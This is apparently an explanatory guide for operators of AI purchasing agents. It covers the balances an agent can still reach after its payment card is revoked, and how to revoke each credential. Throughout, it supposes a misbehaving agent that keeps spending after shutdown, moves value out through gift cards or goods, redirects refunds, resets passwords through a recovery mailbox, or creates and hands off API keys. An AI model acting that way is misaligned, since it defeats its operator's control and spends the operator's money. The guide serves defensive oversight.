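New OpenAI API accounts use prepaid billing, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, so even an ordinary purchase of access creates a stored balance. Customers on monthly billing can also buy credit in advance, which OpenAI deducts from their invoices.

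The one-year expiry, which OpenAI can't extend, limits how long a residual balance can last. If an agent last purchased credit on 1 March 2027, all of its purchased credit would normally expire by 1 March 2028. Anthropic's *Credit Terms* set a similar limit of one calendar year, counted from the notice that confirms the order or from the date Anthropic issues the credit. An agent could therefore still have credit to spend for up to a year after its operator believes it has been shut down.

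OpenAI also caps how much credit an account can hold at one time. According to *What is prepaid billing*, the cap depends on the account's "trust tier", which is based on its usage and payment history. The smallest purchase is $5. The cap doesn't limit how much an agent can spend over a month, because the agent can use up its credit and buy more. OpenAI sets the tier, so the operator can't rely on the cap to match the agent's budget.

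An agent may also have more to spend than the operator's card statement shows. OpenAI accounts can hold free credits, which OpenAI uses up before purchased ones. If an account has $20 of free credit and the agent buys another $50, the agent can use $70 worth of the API, but the statement shows only $50.

OpenAI may cancel a customer's credits or close the account if the customer tries to sell, give away or trade the credits. This ban keeps the credits in one account, but someone else can still benefit from them, because an agent with a working API key can make model calls for an outsider and pass on the results.

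Cloud credit raises the same questions but may have more uses. If a provider sells servers, storage and databases as well as AI models, its credit might pay for any of them. Some of those services can run other software, including another agent. The operator should check which services the credit covers and whether it covers products that other companies sell through the provider.

### App-store balances

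App-store balances can buy products from many developers, but the range differs between stores. Customers can use a Google Play balance only for digital content sold in the same currency as the balance. They can't use it to buy hardware from the Google Store or to top up Google Pay or another payment method. They also can't transfer content they've bought between accounts, even if they own both.

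An Apple balance has more uses than Google Play credit because it also buys hardware. Apps bought with Google Play credit stay in the account, but if an agent spends $100 of Apple credit on headphones, whoever receives the parcel can keep them, give them away or sell them. Apple forbids transfers of the balance, but an agent can still move its value out of the account by buying goods.

Apple accepts US balances only for purchases in the United States and doesn't ship to post office boxes. A customer can spend the balance in Apple's physical shops with a virtual card, but this requires an iPhone or Apple Watch, so an agent that works only through a web browser would need a person's help. Some Apple gift cards can be used only for hardware.

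For digital content, Apple takes money from the balance first and may charge any shortfall to a payment method on file. The card charge can therefore be less than the purchase price, as it can with a staged wallet. If Apple can't charge a card, it asks for another payment method or cancels the purchase.

Apple's terms set no expiry date for the balance. Unlike API credit, money left in an Apple account could remain there for several years after a shutdown, and an agent or person who still had access to the account could spend it.

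### Store balances and store credit

What a store balance can be used for depends mostly on what the store sells. Credit at a garden-tool shop can be spent only on garden tools. An Amazon balance can be spent on goods from many departments and from independent sellers, so it has considerably more uses than either app-store balance.

Amazon combines money from several sources in this balance, including redeemed gift cards, reloads from a payment card, allowances, and cash paid in with a barcode at a shop. An operator who looks only for gift card purchases may miss other ways an account was funded.

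The Amazon balance can't be spent on Amazon's sites outside the United States. It also can't be used to buy Amazon gift cards or "open loop" prepaid cards, which work at any shop that accepts the card's network. Without the restriction on prepaid cards, an agent could turn credit at one retailer into a card for almost any retailer.

Amazon may ask the customer to confirm their identity or add another payment method before it applies a balance to a purchase. If the operator has already cancelled the agent's only card, a request for another payment method might block the purchase. But Amazon decides when to ask, so the operator can't rely on this as a control.

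Although Amazon currently stops AI agents from buying on its site, its row is still a useful example of a general retailer's terms, and a retailer that admits agents may have similar terms. Smaller shops may also issue store credit for returns under separate rules, so an operator should check whether that credit has its own expiry date.

### Seller balances

A seller balance contains money from customers, so it can grow without a top-up from the operator. An agent that runs an online shop might need access to this balance to issue refunds or check whether a buyer has paid.

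A PayPal business account's balance can be used in more ways once PayPal has verified the business, even if the amount stays the same. Before verification, the business can only keep the balance in the account, transfer it to a linked bank account or debit card, withdraw it by cheque, or use it to pay what it owes PayPal. After verification, the business can also shop with the balance and send it to other people. An agent with access to $500 in the account gains both abilities when PayPal confirms the company's details.

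The unverified balance is hard to rank. A seller can't spend it directly, even on a $5 notebook, but can move it to a bank account and buy anything from there. It therefore ranks above the Amazon balance, which can buy many things but can't be turned into cash.

PayPal's verification confirms the identity of the business, not the person or program using the account. Most operators would complete it themselves before giving an agent access, so it wouldn't restrict the agent. PayPal also lets a business give employees access to only some of the account's features, which is closer to what an operator needs.

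Marketplaces that hold sellers' money set their own terms, which may be stricter or looser than PayPal's. One marketplace might pay proceeds only to a bank account the seller registered in advance, while another might also let the seller spend them on advertising or inventory. The operator should find out who can change the payout account, because that person or agent can redirect the proceeds.

### Wallets that can pay other users

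A personal PayPal Balance account has the widest range of uses of any balance in the table. The account holder can buy from sellers that accept PayPal and send money to friends or family. Recipients without a PayPal account have to open one to claim the money.

A PayPal balance can also be spent with sellers that don't offer PayPal at checkout. With a PayPal debit card, the customer can spend it in shops and withdraw cash from ATMs. PayPal may provide a bank account number that lets the customer pay merchants by direct debit, and eligible customers can buy certain cryptocurrencies. An operator who puts PayPal on an allowlist and lets the agent load the balance has in practice approved a very large number of payees.

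PayPal must verify a person's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number before it opens the account. The customer must also be an adult resident of the United States or one of its territories. An AI agent can't meet these requirements, so it would have to use a person's account. The person's ordinary PayPal login also gives access to the balance, so an operator who shares that login only to let the agent look up receipts may give the agent much more power than intended.

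Payouts aren't a problem if the agent can send money only to the operator's own bank account, because the money returns to its owner. They become risky if the agent can link a new account or pay other people. When a customer links a bank account to PayPal by typing in its number, PayPal sends two deposits of less than $1 each and asks the customer to confirm them. Confirming the deposits helps show that the customer has access to the bank account, but it doesn't show that the operator approved the account.

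PayPal's holds are also a limited safeguard. PayPal can hold a payment into the account if it considers the payment risky, usually for up to 21 days and sometimes for up to 180. It can also limit an account if it suspects someone is using it without the owner's knowledge. But PayPal makes these decisions by confidential criteria, and an agent that logs in with valid details and makes ordinary-looking payments may not trigger a hold or limit.

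The operator may also have to bear the loss. PayPal covers unauthorised payments, but it doesn't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave someone their login and that person exceeded their authority. The customer remains responsible unless they had already told PayPal that the person was no longer allowed to make transfers. The terms refer to people, so it's unclear how PayPal would apply them to an AI agent. An operator who has shared a login should assume the rule applies and tell PayPal promptly when withdrawing the agent's authority.

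### How gift cards make a balance transferable

A gift card can be more powerful than the balance it creates because, until someone redeems it, it is essentially a code that works for whoever has it. Amazon's *Gift Card Redemption Issues* warns customers that someone else with the code or redemption link may have added the money to a different account. After redemption, the balance can't move to another account.

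An agent can spend $100 at Amazon by reloading the operator's account balance or by buying a gift card and leaving it unredeemed. Both buy the same goods, but the agent can give the gift card's $100 to anyone by sending them a short code, and the operator's account won't show a transfer of money to that person. An unredeemed gift card therefore belongs above an ordinary store balance in the order. It still has fewer uses than a wallet with payouts, because the recipient has to spend it at one retailer.

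A redeemed balance generally can't be turned back into a gift card. Amazon and Apple don't let customers use one to buy more of their gift cards, and Google blocks gift card purchases with a Play balance in its Play app. These restrictions don't apply to the agent's payment card, so the agent may still be able to buy a gift card with new money from the operator. The payment card's issuer may see only an ordinary purchase from the shop.

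A retailer can also sell gift cards for other companies. Amazon's *Specialty Gift Cards* describes cards that customers buy on Amazon but can redeem only with the retailer named on the card. If Amazon is on the allowlist and that retailer isn't, the agent can still buy a card on Amazon and spend it there. The retailer named on the card sets the terms, so the operator can't learn from Amazon's rules when the card expires or what it can buy.

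It is less clear whether the agent can buy one of these cards with an existing Amazon balance. Amazon rules this out for "certain third-party gift cards", which suggests that it may allow it for others. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent can spend an Amazon balance only with sellers on Amazon.

Amazon forbids customers from selling gift cards for cash, exchanging them for other prepaid products or using them to pay for things elsewhere. It can refuse to redeem a card or act against the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but the code may still work until Amazon notices. A ban on transferring a redeemed balance is more reliable if the platform offers no way to make the transfer. An operator reading the terms should therefore check whether the platform's systems block the uses it prohibits.

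### Transferable API credit in TokenBank

Current API credit is near the bottom of the order because providers don't let customers transfer it. *TokenBank* (Chang and Zhou, 2026), a September paper from Nexilume Research, describes financial infrastructure for AI services that would let customers transfer credit. The system also includes contracts for future API prices, shares of service revenue and compensation for outages.

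TokenBank divides a prepaid balance into lots. Each lot is an amount of credit with its own start date, optional expiry date and record of whether it qualifies for a refund. Part of a lot may be locked, so the account temporarily can't spend it. If *r* is the amount remaining in a lot and *k* is the locked part, the account can spend *r* − *k* from that lot. The account's available balance is the sum of these amounts across all active, unexpired lots.

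When the account buys a service, TokenBank uses the lot with the earliest expiry date first and lots without an expiry date last.

An account has $40 of credit that expires on 31 March, $60 that expires on 30 June and $20 that never expires. $10 of the June lot is locked, so the available balance is $40 + $50 + $20 = $110. On 1 March, an agent buys a service for $70. TokenBank takes all $40 from the March lot and $30 from the June lot, which leaves $20 available in the June lot and $20 in the lot without an expiry date. If the agent then tries to buy something for $45, TokenBank rejects the purchase because only $40 is available.

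A transferred lot keeps its original expiry date and refund eligibility. If the account above sends its remaining $20 from the June lot to another account, the recipient must still use it before 30 June. Without the expiry rule, two accounts could prevent credit from ever expiring by sending it back and forth. The refund rule prevents a transfer from turning non-refundable credit into refundable credit.

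Transferring credit changes who can spend it, which is the main concern for an operator. If an agent has sent its credit to another account, closing the agent's account won't stop the recipient from using it. TokenBank links transferred credit to its source, which could help the platform trace it, but an operator would probably need the platform's cooperation to do so. The expiry date would still limit how long the recipient could use the credit.

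Balances with the same accounting unit can have different uses. *TokenBank* notes that prepaid credit and a right to future revenue may share a unit, but only the credit can buy API calls. The revenue right pays its holder a share of a service's income. An account page that added the two amounts together would hide this difference.

Nexilume has built and tested the system, but the paper doesn't establish that it is in commercial use. The tests of its payment functions used synthetic money in isolated research accounts. All 206 backend regression tests passed, and a run of 760 operations, eight at a time, produced no discrepancies in the accounts. These results are good evidence that the accounting works under test conditions. The main summary of contract tests covers price contracts, revenue rights and compensation claims, but not the transfer of a prepaid lot.

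The paper links to public code and a website for Nexilume's cloud service, but it reports no commercial revenue. For now, operators are more likely to encounter API credit with terms like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If a provider adopted transferable lots, its credit would rank much higher in the order, and operators would have to reconsider a balance that had seemed fairly safe.

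## How a balance grows without a new approved payment

An operator who adds up every card payment from an agent to a platform can still underestimate the agent's balance there. A shop may refund a purchase as store credit, customers may pay for goods that the agent has listed, and the platform may add promotional credit or cashback. None of these involves a new payment from the operator's card, so the card issuer has nothing to check against the allowlist.

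### A $90 return, step by step

An agent buys a $90 drill from Acme Supplies with the operator's card. Acme is on the allowlist, so the charge goes through. The drill turns out to be the wrong model, so the agent logs in to its Acme account, requests a return and arranges for someone to post the drill back.

The agent doesn't need the card to return a purchase. According to Visa's *Improve the Customer Return Process* (2019), a question-and-answer sheet for merchants, a shop can start a return by scanning the original receipt, which identifies the card.

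If Acme refunds the card, it first asks the issuer to authorise the refund, much as it did for the purchase. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) set the timetable for Mastercard cards. The issuer shows the $90 to the operator as a pending credit. Acme's acquirer must submit the final record within five days of the refund, and the issuer must credit the account within a day of receiving it, unless it has grounds for a temporary hold.

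If Acme gives store credit instead, it only changes its own records. It adds $90 to the agent's account and sends the issuer nothing.

| | Refund to the card | Store credit |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost on the operator's card | $0 | $90 |
| Balance in the agent's Acme account | $0 | $90 |
| What the issuer receives about the return | A refund request, then a final record | Nothing |

With store credit, the agent has $90 to spend on anything Acme sells, but the card statement still shows a $90 purchase from an approved supplier. The operator would reasonably assume that the company owns a drill.

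An operator could notice the missing refund by comparing Acme's return confirmations with the credits on the card. This can take some work if the agent returns things often, because a refund doesn't always identify the purchase it belongs to. Visa told merchants in 2019 that a refund request needs no reference to the original purchase. Mastercard recommends including a reference where possible and scheduled a second field for it from April 2026.

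### When a shop may give credit instead

Under Mastercard's rules, a merchant must accept returns unless it disclosed other terms at the time of the sale. It must normally refund a Mastercard purchase to the same card account, or to a replacement card that the same issuer gave the same cardholder. Acme therefore can't simply choose to credit the agent's store account.

But a merchant can set special terms in advance, such as "In-Store Credit Only", one of Mastercard's examples. The merchant has to disclose the terms clearly enough that a reasonable person would notice them before buying. Online, the customer can accept them by ticking a box or clicking a "Submit" button, and the terms then govern any dispute.

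Agents may tick such boxes as a routine part of checkout. An agent that compares prices and delivery times but ignores the returns policy could commit the operator to store credit before anything has gone wrong. Mastercard's rule refers to acceptance by the cardholder, so it's unclear whether an agent's click is enough, though the shop will probably argue that it is.

The operator has a stronger case if the shop never disclosed the policy. Quavo's *Credit Not Processed*, a guide to card disputes, lists proof of an improperly disclosed in-store credit among the supporting documents for a Mastercard dispute. The operator would still need to discover the credit and have a copy of the terms the agent saw at checkout.

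Visa also lets merchants set their own returns policy, including a refusal to give refunds, if the policy is lawful and they disclose it when the customer buys. Visa's rules also allow store credit as a fallback for certain returns. *Visa reminder on refund best practices* (2026), a notice from Checkout.com about refunds in Europe, lists the conditions. The merchant must be unable to refund either the original card or another Visa account, for at least one of these reasons:

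- The customer has no proof of purchase.
- The person returning the item received it as a gift.
- The customer paid with a Visa prepaid card and has since thrown it away.
- The issuer declined the refund.

An operator can cause the last of these by closing the card.

### Returns after the operator closes the card

On Monday, the operator notices the agent behaving oddly and closes the agent's card. The drill reaches Acme on Wednesday. Acme asks the issuer to authorise a $90 refund, but the issuer declines.

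Visa says the most common reason for declining a refund is that the original account is no longer available or valid, and Neat's *VISA Return Authorization Mandate* specifically mentions closed accounts. Visa instructs the merchant to then ask the customer for another Visa card. If the customer doesn't have one, the merchant refunds them by another method, which can be store credit.

The agent may be the customer in this conversation. Visa's *Requirements and Best Practices for Purchase Return Authorization Messages for Acquirers* (2020) also permits a refund to a different Visa account after a decline. Neither Visa document includes an instruction to check who owns that account. A shop might insist on the same name, but if it doesn't, an agent with access to another card could choose where the $90 goes.

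If a refund to a Mastercard is declined, the merchant follows its own policy on how to refund the purchase. Mastercard lists cash, a cheque and a prepaid card as possible methods. Merchants with Mastercard's approval can also send a "fast refund" to a different account. Stax Payments' *Refund Guidelines* also describe refunds that merchants settle outside the card network. A prepaid card could be worse for the operator than store credit, because the agent could spend it at many more shops.

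Closing a card can therefore turn money being refunded to the operator into a residual balance. The operator may be able to avoid this by blocking purchases but leaving the account open for refunds. Mastercard advises issuers to approve refunds to any open account and doesn't let them decline a refund for insufficient funds, so a card with a spending limit of zero should still be able to receive the $90.

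Refunds to short-lived cards are less predictable. A used single-use card may or may not accept them, depending on how the issuer connects it to the underlying account, so the operator should ask the issuer. Mastercard allows issuers of non-reloadable prepaid cards to refuse refunds. If an operator chose such a card to limit the agent's spending, money from returned goods may stay at the shop.

### Sale proceeds

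The figures in this example of a seller balance are invented, because each marketplace sets its own fees and payout rules.

The agent buys ten lamps from an approved wholesaler for $30 each. This $300 charge is the only payment checked against the allowlist. The agent lists the lamps on a marketplace for $50 each, and eight sell in the first week. The customers pay the marketplace $400 with their own cards, and their card issuers approve the payments. The operator's issuer is not involved.

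The marketplace keeps a 10% fee ($40). It also holds back 20% of the sales ($80) as a reserve for returns and releases whatever is left 30 days later. The marketplace makes payouts every two weeks, and the other $280 is available to the seller until the next one.

| Day | Event | Available | In reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Eight lamps have sold | $280 | $80 |
| 14 | The marketplace pays out the available money | $0 | $80 |
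| 20 | One customer returns a lamp; the marketplace refunds $50 and cancels its $5 fee | $0 | $35 |
| 37 | The marketplace releases the reserve | $35 | $0 |

The account holds *C* − *F* − *R* − *W*, where *C* is what customers have paid, *F* the fees, *R* the refunds to customers and *W* the payouts so far. The amount available is this balance minus the reserve. On day 20, the account holds $400 − $35 − $50 − $280 = $35, all of it in reserve.

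If the operator cancels the agent's card on day 10, the $280 is unaffected. The payout on day 14 sends it to the operator if the registered bank account is the operator's and the agent hasn't already spent or redirected the money. Daily payouts would leave less in the account at any one time. The agent can't use the reserve on day 10, but the last $35 becomes available almost four weeks after the card stops working. Payment companies can hold money even longer. PayPal, for example, occasionally holds it for up to 180 days.

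The balance can grow even after the operator cancels the card. The two unsold lamps are still listed, and if a warehouse ships orders automatically, the agent doesn't have to do anything. If both lamps sell on day 12, customers pay another $100. After the fee and reserve, $70 of that is available immediately.

A spending limit on the card doesn't limit this kind of balance. The agent spent $300, but it can sell the ten lamps for $500 before fees and might use the proceeds to buy more stock. An agent that sells software or written work may not need the initial $300.

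Sale proceeds also can't be refunded to the operator's card, though an unused deposit sometimes can. Mastercard already let gambling and gaming merchants refund unspent money. *New use cases for Mastercard refunds* (2026), a Checkout.com notice, reports that Mastercard now lets cryptocurrency and securities merchants do the same if the refund relates to a purchase within the last 90 days. None of these merchants may use refunds to pay out winnings, earnings or other proceeds. If an agent deposits $200 with such a merchant and doesn't spend it, the merchant can refund it to the card but must pay out any profit another way.

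### Promotional and referral credits

A platform can also add money to an account itself, for example as credit for new customers, a reward for referring others or compensation for a fault.

A cloud provider might give new customers $100 of credit without first asking for a card. If an agent opens an account there, the card records won't show the account or its balance. The operator would have to find the account another way, such as through a welcome email.

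Promotional credit usually has few uses and expires quickly, but referral credit can keep growing. If a platform pays $10 in credit for each new customer, an agent earns $300 when 30 people sign up through its referral link, and some of them may sign up after the operator has cancelled the agent's card.

### Cashback that remains after a refund

A refund to the original card can leave a balance in the agent's store account. If Acme pays 5% cashback in store credit, the agent earned $4.50 when it bought the $90 drill. Acme has to take that $4.50 back separately when it refunds the card.

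In *Refunded but Rewarded*, Rashid and Rath (2026) investigated how card issuers handle this. They used six of their own accounts, each with a different US issuer, and kept every purchase below $50. The paper identifies the issuers only as A to F.

Issuer A paid 5% cashback on a debit card soon after each purchase. Rashid and Rath moved the cashback to another account, then returned the goods for refunds. The issuer never reclaimed the cashback. Issuer B calculated rewards at the end of each statement period and credited them automatically. It did not reclaim rewards when the researchers returned goods in the following period.

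Issuers C, D and E deducted rewards after a return, even if this made the reward balance negative. Issuer F did too, but it let customers redeem rewards within days and deducted them only when the statement closed.

Rashid and Rath propose proportional clawback, in which the share of the reward that the company takes back equals the share of the price that the merchant refunds. If the purchase cost *a*, the original reward was *R* and the merchant refunds *x*, the company deducts (*x*/*a*) × *R*. Their example is a $100 purchase with a $5 reward, followed by two $50 refunds. The last column below adds the case where the customer has already redeemed the reward.

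| Event | Reward still attached to the purchase | Balance if the customer keeps the reward | Balance if the customer redeems it before the refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the purchase, and any redemption | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| First $50 refund | $2.50 | $2.50 | −$2.50 |
| Second $50 refund | $0.00 | $0.00 | −$5.00 |

The calculation has to use the original reward each time. If the merchant makes two $40 refunds instead, each should remove $2, for a total of $4. If the system applied 40% to the remaining $3 for the second refund, it would remove only $1.20 and leave the customer with 80 cents too much. The company must also keep a record of the original reward for as long as the account exists, because a refund can arrive months later.

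In the formal part of the paper, the customer's reward balance plus everything they have redeemed must not exceed what the programme allows for their net spending, which is purchases minus refunds. A 1% programme allows at most 0.01 × max(*s*, 0) in rewards for net spending of *s*. Issuer A broke this limit because the researchers kept the cashback after refunds reduced their net spending on the returned goods to zero.

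Rashid and Rath argue that their method satisfies the limit once the company has processed all refunds. The argument assumes, among other things, that every refund reaches the reward system and that customers can't close an account with a negative balance. They call the argument semi-formal and did not produce a machine-checked proof.

Even if the argument is correct, the company may not get its money back. In the last row of the table, the customer has redeemed $5 and has a balance of −$5. These add up to zero, so the limit holds, but the $5 has left the account, and the company recovers it only from future rewards. The paper raises this problem for issuer F, whose customers can stop using the card, but it seems to apply to C, D and E as well. It would also apply to an agent after shutdown, since the agent would buy nothing and earn no rewards to repay the debt.

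The experiments are good evidence that two live systems left rewards in place after refunds, and issuer A has confirmed the flaw. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers tested only accounts they already held. The paper's figure of $6 million a year in lost rewards is an illustration that assumes 1% of a million customers each take the maximum of $600 a year. Neither the percentage nor the number of customers comes from data.

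Rashid and Rath present their proposed method as pseudocode and did not run it in a live reward system. They suggest airline, hotel and cryptocurrency programmes may have similar flaws, but they tested only card issuers. An operator therefore has to check how a shop or wallet treats its own rewards. Reward amounts will usually be much smaller than a $90 store credit or a week's sales.

### Automatic top-ups

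Each automatic top-up does involve a new payment, so the issuer can check it against the allowlist. It passes because the payee is an approved platform. The agent may have turned on automatic top-ups months earlier and doesn't have to request each one.

In the example from Visa's wallet guide, the wallet loads $50 whenever the balance falls to $10. If the operator cancels the agent's card when the wallet holds $14, the agent can still buy something for $6. That leaves $8, so the wallet tries to load $50, but the issuer declines the charge. If the account has no other source of money, the agent has only the $8 left.

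The wallet can still reload if someone has also saved the company's main card or bank account on the platform. Some platforms may try this second source automatically, and others may ask the account holder to choose a source, which an agent with a working login could do. Once that source is charged, the wallet holds $58 and can load another $50 each time the balance runs low. An agent that spends $50 a day this way would cost the operator $1,500 over 30 days, even though the agent's own card no longer works. The main card may also have a much higher limit and no payee allowlist.

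Replacing a card instead of closing it helps refunds reach the operator, but it may keep top-ups going. Visa's Account Updater service gives participating merchants new details for reissued cards, and Visa recommends that they use it for refunds. A platform that also uses it to update saved payment methods could charge the replacement card without anyone entering the new number. The operator should therefore turn off automatic top-ups and remove every saved payment method from the platform account before replacing the card.

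## What revoking a payment credential reaches and what it leaves

Cancelling an agent's card blocks new charges to that card, but the agent may still be logged in at a marketplace, hold an API key for a cloud account, and be able to reset the passwords for both. Different companies issue these credentials, so a full shutdown takes several steps, some of which take effect only after a delay.

### The order of revocation

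An operator can work through the credentials in the order below, starting with those that draw on its own money and ending with those that control the platform account.

| Step | What stops | What can continue | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or payment token | New charges | Charges the issuer has already approved | Operator, through the issuer or the token's creator |
| Payment mandate | New payments under the mandate | Payments with tokens the agent has already obtained | The agent's provider or the credential provider |
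| Platform session | The current login | New logins with the same password; API keys | Account owner or platform |
| API keys | Requests made with the deleted keys | Requests made with any other key | Account administrator |
| Delegated access | Renewal of the agent's access | Access tokens that haven't expired | Account owner or the company's login administrator |
| Account ownership and recovery address | Password resets by the agent | Sessions that the platform leaves open | Account owner, otherwise only the platform |

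None of these steps removes money from a stored balance. They only determine whether the agent can get at it.

### Cards

According to Stripe's *Update a card*, setting a card's status to "canceled" permanently blocks new authorisations, while "inactive" blocks them until the operator changes the status back. An operator who isn't sure what has gone wrong can set the card to "inactive" and decide later whether to cancel it. If the agent has permission to create cards, the operator should remove that permission before changing the card's status.

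Neither status affects charges the issuer has already approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that card status and spending controls don't apply to capture, the step in which the merchant collects an approved payment. Merchants normally do this within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Airwallex, another card issuer, also continues to process uncleared transactions after a customer cancels a card.

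Suppose an agent uses a card to add $40 to a marketplace account at 11:50 and the operator cancels the card at noon. The marketplace can still collect the $40 that evening. If it credits the account only then, the agent's balance grows by $40 several hours after the cancellation.

The operator can't withdraw an approval once the issuer has given it. According to Stripe's support page on reversals, *Issuing*, Stripe can't cancel a pending authorisation either, so the cardholder has to ask the merchant to reverse it. If the merchant never collects the money, the hold expires after seven days for most businesses and 31 days for hotels, airlines, cruise lines and car rental companies.

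In rare cases, a merchant collects the money after the hold has expired. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* notes that an expired authorisation still shows the amount a merchant could capture late. An operator should keep checking a cancelled card for at least a month, especially if the agent booked travel with it.

Emburse's *Canceled Cards* confirms that merchants can also refund its cards after cancellation, although other issuers may decline refunds to a closed account.

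### Shared Payment Tokens

A Shared Payment Token needs its own check because the seller holds it. The token refers to a payment method in the Stripe account of the application or AI agent that created it. The account holder can revoke the token at any time, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The seller then can't use it for another payment, and Stripe notifies both the seller and the account holder.

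The operator therefore needs access to that Stripe account or help from the company that runs it. If only the misbehaving agent can send the revocation request, the operator can't rely on revocation.

A token can also remain valid after a purchase. According to documentation from Orb, a billing software company, a seller can charge a recurring token several times, up to its maximum amount. If a token has a $500 maximum and the seller has charged $120, the seller can charge up to $380 more until the token expires or someone revokes it. *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, from Stripe, lists the maximum, the amount captured so far and the expiry time, which an operator needs to calculate the remaining exposure.

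If the token draws on the agent's own virtual card, cancelling that card should make the issuer decline any further charges. But the token may draw on a different card, such as one the user saved in a wallet, so the operator should revoke the token as well.

### Payment mandates

Mandates are harder to cancel because AP2 leaves much of the procedure to the companies that use it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes mandates as long-lived and recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active ones. The user may have signed the mandate in a separate wallet or banking app, but AP2 doesn't specify how to manage it there.

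AP2 relies on the shopping agent to provide the controls for managing mandates, even though its security model treats every agent as a potential attacker. The provider can reduce this weakness by building those controls in ordinary software that the language model can't change. An operator should test the controls before relying on them in an emergency.

The companies that verify a mandate may not learn that the user has withdrawn it. AP2's verification rules require them to check the chain of signatures, compare the open and closed mandates and evaluate each constraint, but include no separate step for checking whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. The rules do refer to another technical draft for checking the signatures, and individual providers can add their own checks.

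BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* makes the stronger criticism that AP2 version 0.1 had no way to revoke an agent's authority while the agent was running. BIAN, a banking standards body, is promoting a protocol to fill this gap, and the current version of AP2 is 0.2. The omission of revocation from the current list of checks is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that any particular provider lacks a revocation system.

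Without reliable revocation, the expiry time matters most. AP2 recommends limiting a mandate to the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. If a user signs a one-hour mandate at noon and wants to stop the agent at 12:10, the mandate could remain valid for another 50 minutes. A mandate that allows twelve monthly payments has to last for most of a year, so waiting for it to expire isn't a realistic way to stop the agent.

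The operator can also stop the payments by canceling the card or other payment method behind the mandate, or by disabling the agent's signing key, which an agent working alone needs to turn an open mandate into a payment. Disabling the key works only if no one has copied it. A payment token that the agent obtained before the shutdown may still work, since AP2 allows but doesn't require companies to invalidate issued tokens when mandates overlap.

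### Platform sessions

After these steps, the agent should be unable to make new payments from the operator's money, but it can still use value already on a platform. A session is the period when the platform treats a browser as logged in, usually because the browser holds a small file called a cookie.

According to Microsoft's administrator guide for Entra ID, its central login service for businesses, when someone uses Entra to log in to a separate application, their browser receives one session token from Entra and another from the application. Entra can't directly cancel the application's token, and the application may never check with Entra again while that token remains valid.

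Disabling an agent's company login may leave the agent logged in at a supplier, which has to end that session under its own rules. Many marketplaces also have their own usernames and passwords, which a central login service doesn't control.

Ending the session isn't enough if the agent has the password, because it can log in again. In Microsoft's guide, the administrator disables the user's account before cancelling the tokens that renew access. The equivalent at a marketplace is to change the password and then log out every device. Platforms differ on whether a password change also logs out every device, so an operator can't assume it does.

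The operator can also stop the agent's program if it runs on a machine the operator controls. The Paypers reports that each Navoka agent runs on its own isolated machine, which Wirex erases when the user revokes access. Erasing the machine should remove any cookies stored only there, but it doesn't cancel the sessions at the merchants. A cookie copied elsewhere could still work, and a platform could still send an order that the agent scheduled earlier.

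### API keys

Logging the agent out of a cloud provider's website usually doesn't affect its API keys. A program with a working key can spend prepaid credit without opening the website. Many keys also remain valid until someone deletes them.

The operator should delete every key that the agent created or could read. An agent might have one key for testing and another for its main work, and deleting one leaves the other active. If the agent has passed a key to another program, that program can keep using the balance after the agent stops.

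The operator revokes API keys after ending sessions because an agent still logged in as an administrator could create a replacement key. The operator should then check the list of keys again, since some platforms also let programs create them.

### Delegated access

With delegated access, an account owner lets an application act in the account without giving it the password. The application typically receives a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewal, but the application can generally use its current access token until that token expires.

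Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. If Entra issues one at 11:55 and an administrator disables the account at noon, an application that checks only the token may continue to accept it until 12:55. In general, such an application may accept a token for the rest of its lifetime after the operator revokes access.

Longer token lifetimes make this delay worse. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rejects changes to the one-hour default. It warns that if someone stole an eight-hour token, the department couldn't end the session until the eight hours had passed.

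Microsoft has a faster system, continuous access evaluation, for applications that support it. It introduced the system partly because customers worried about the delay between a change in someone's status and its enforcement. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra and the application exchange information about security changes almost immediately. The application can then refuse a token before it expires.

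These figures describe company accounts in Entra, so an operator shouldn't assume that a marketplace also uses one-hour tokens. They are most useful as a reason to ask the platform how long its tokens last, whether it can cancel them early, and whether it notifies connected applications.

An agent may also have passed some of its authority to other agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris. A coordinating agent has a $5,000 budget and gives a flight agent authority to spend $1,500 of it. If the user cancels the coordinator's authority, the flight agent may still have a signed token that looks valid.

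An airline that checks only a token's signature and expiry date won't notice that the token has been revoked. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that revoking a token is extremely difficult or even impossible if the recipient checks it entirely offline. One of their solutions is for the airline to trace the flight agent's authority back to the user and refuse the booking if anyone in between has lost their authority. Another is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and deny renewal after a revocation.

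Both solutions add some delay to ordinary purchases, and so would an online service that checks whether a token is still valid. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases. That seems right for payments, where another second at checkout usually does much less harm than an hour of unwanted access. But their paper is a proposal and includes no trial with real merchants.

### Account ownership and recovery

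Account access means having a working login, key or token. Account ownership means being the person or company the platform recognises as the account holder. The owner can usually close the account, change its recovery details and ask the platform's support staff for help.

Ownership and control of an account often belong to different parties. An operator can own a marketplace account and give an agent access to it. If the agent then changes the password, the operator still owns the account but can't log in. An agent can also have complete practical control of an account that the platform considers the operator's.

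If the agent can read the mailbox that receives password-reset messages, it can undo the earlier steps by requesting a new password and logging back in. The operator therefore has to remove the agent's access to the mailbox or replace the recovery address. The operator also needs to check whether the agent has access to recovery phone numbers, backup codes or passkeys.

An operator with full control of the account should change these details along with the password. This step comes last in the table because an operator without that control may need the platform's help, and the platform will probably ask for proof of ownership. Invoices, a company email address and records of the card payments could help, but paying for a balance doesn't necessarily prove ownership of the account that holds it.

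### Calculating the residual balance

The residual balance depends on how much each account holds and whether the agent can still get in. For one account, the balance *B* at revocation time *T* is:

*B*(*T*) = *O* + *U* + *K* − *S* − *P* − *X*

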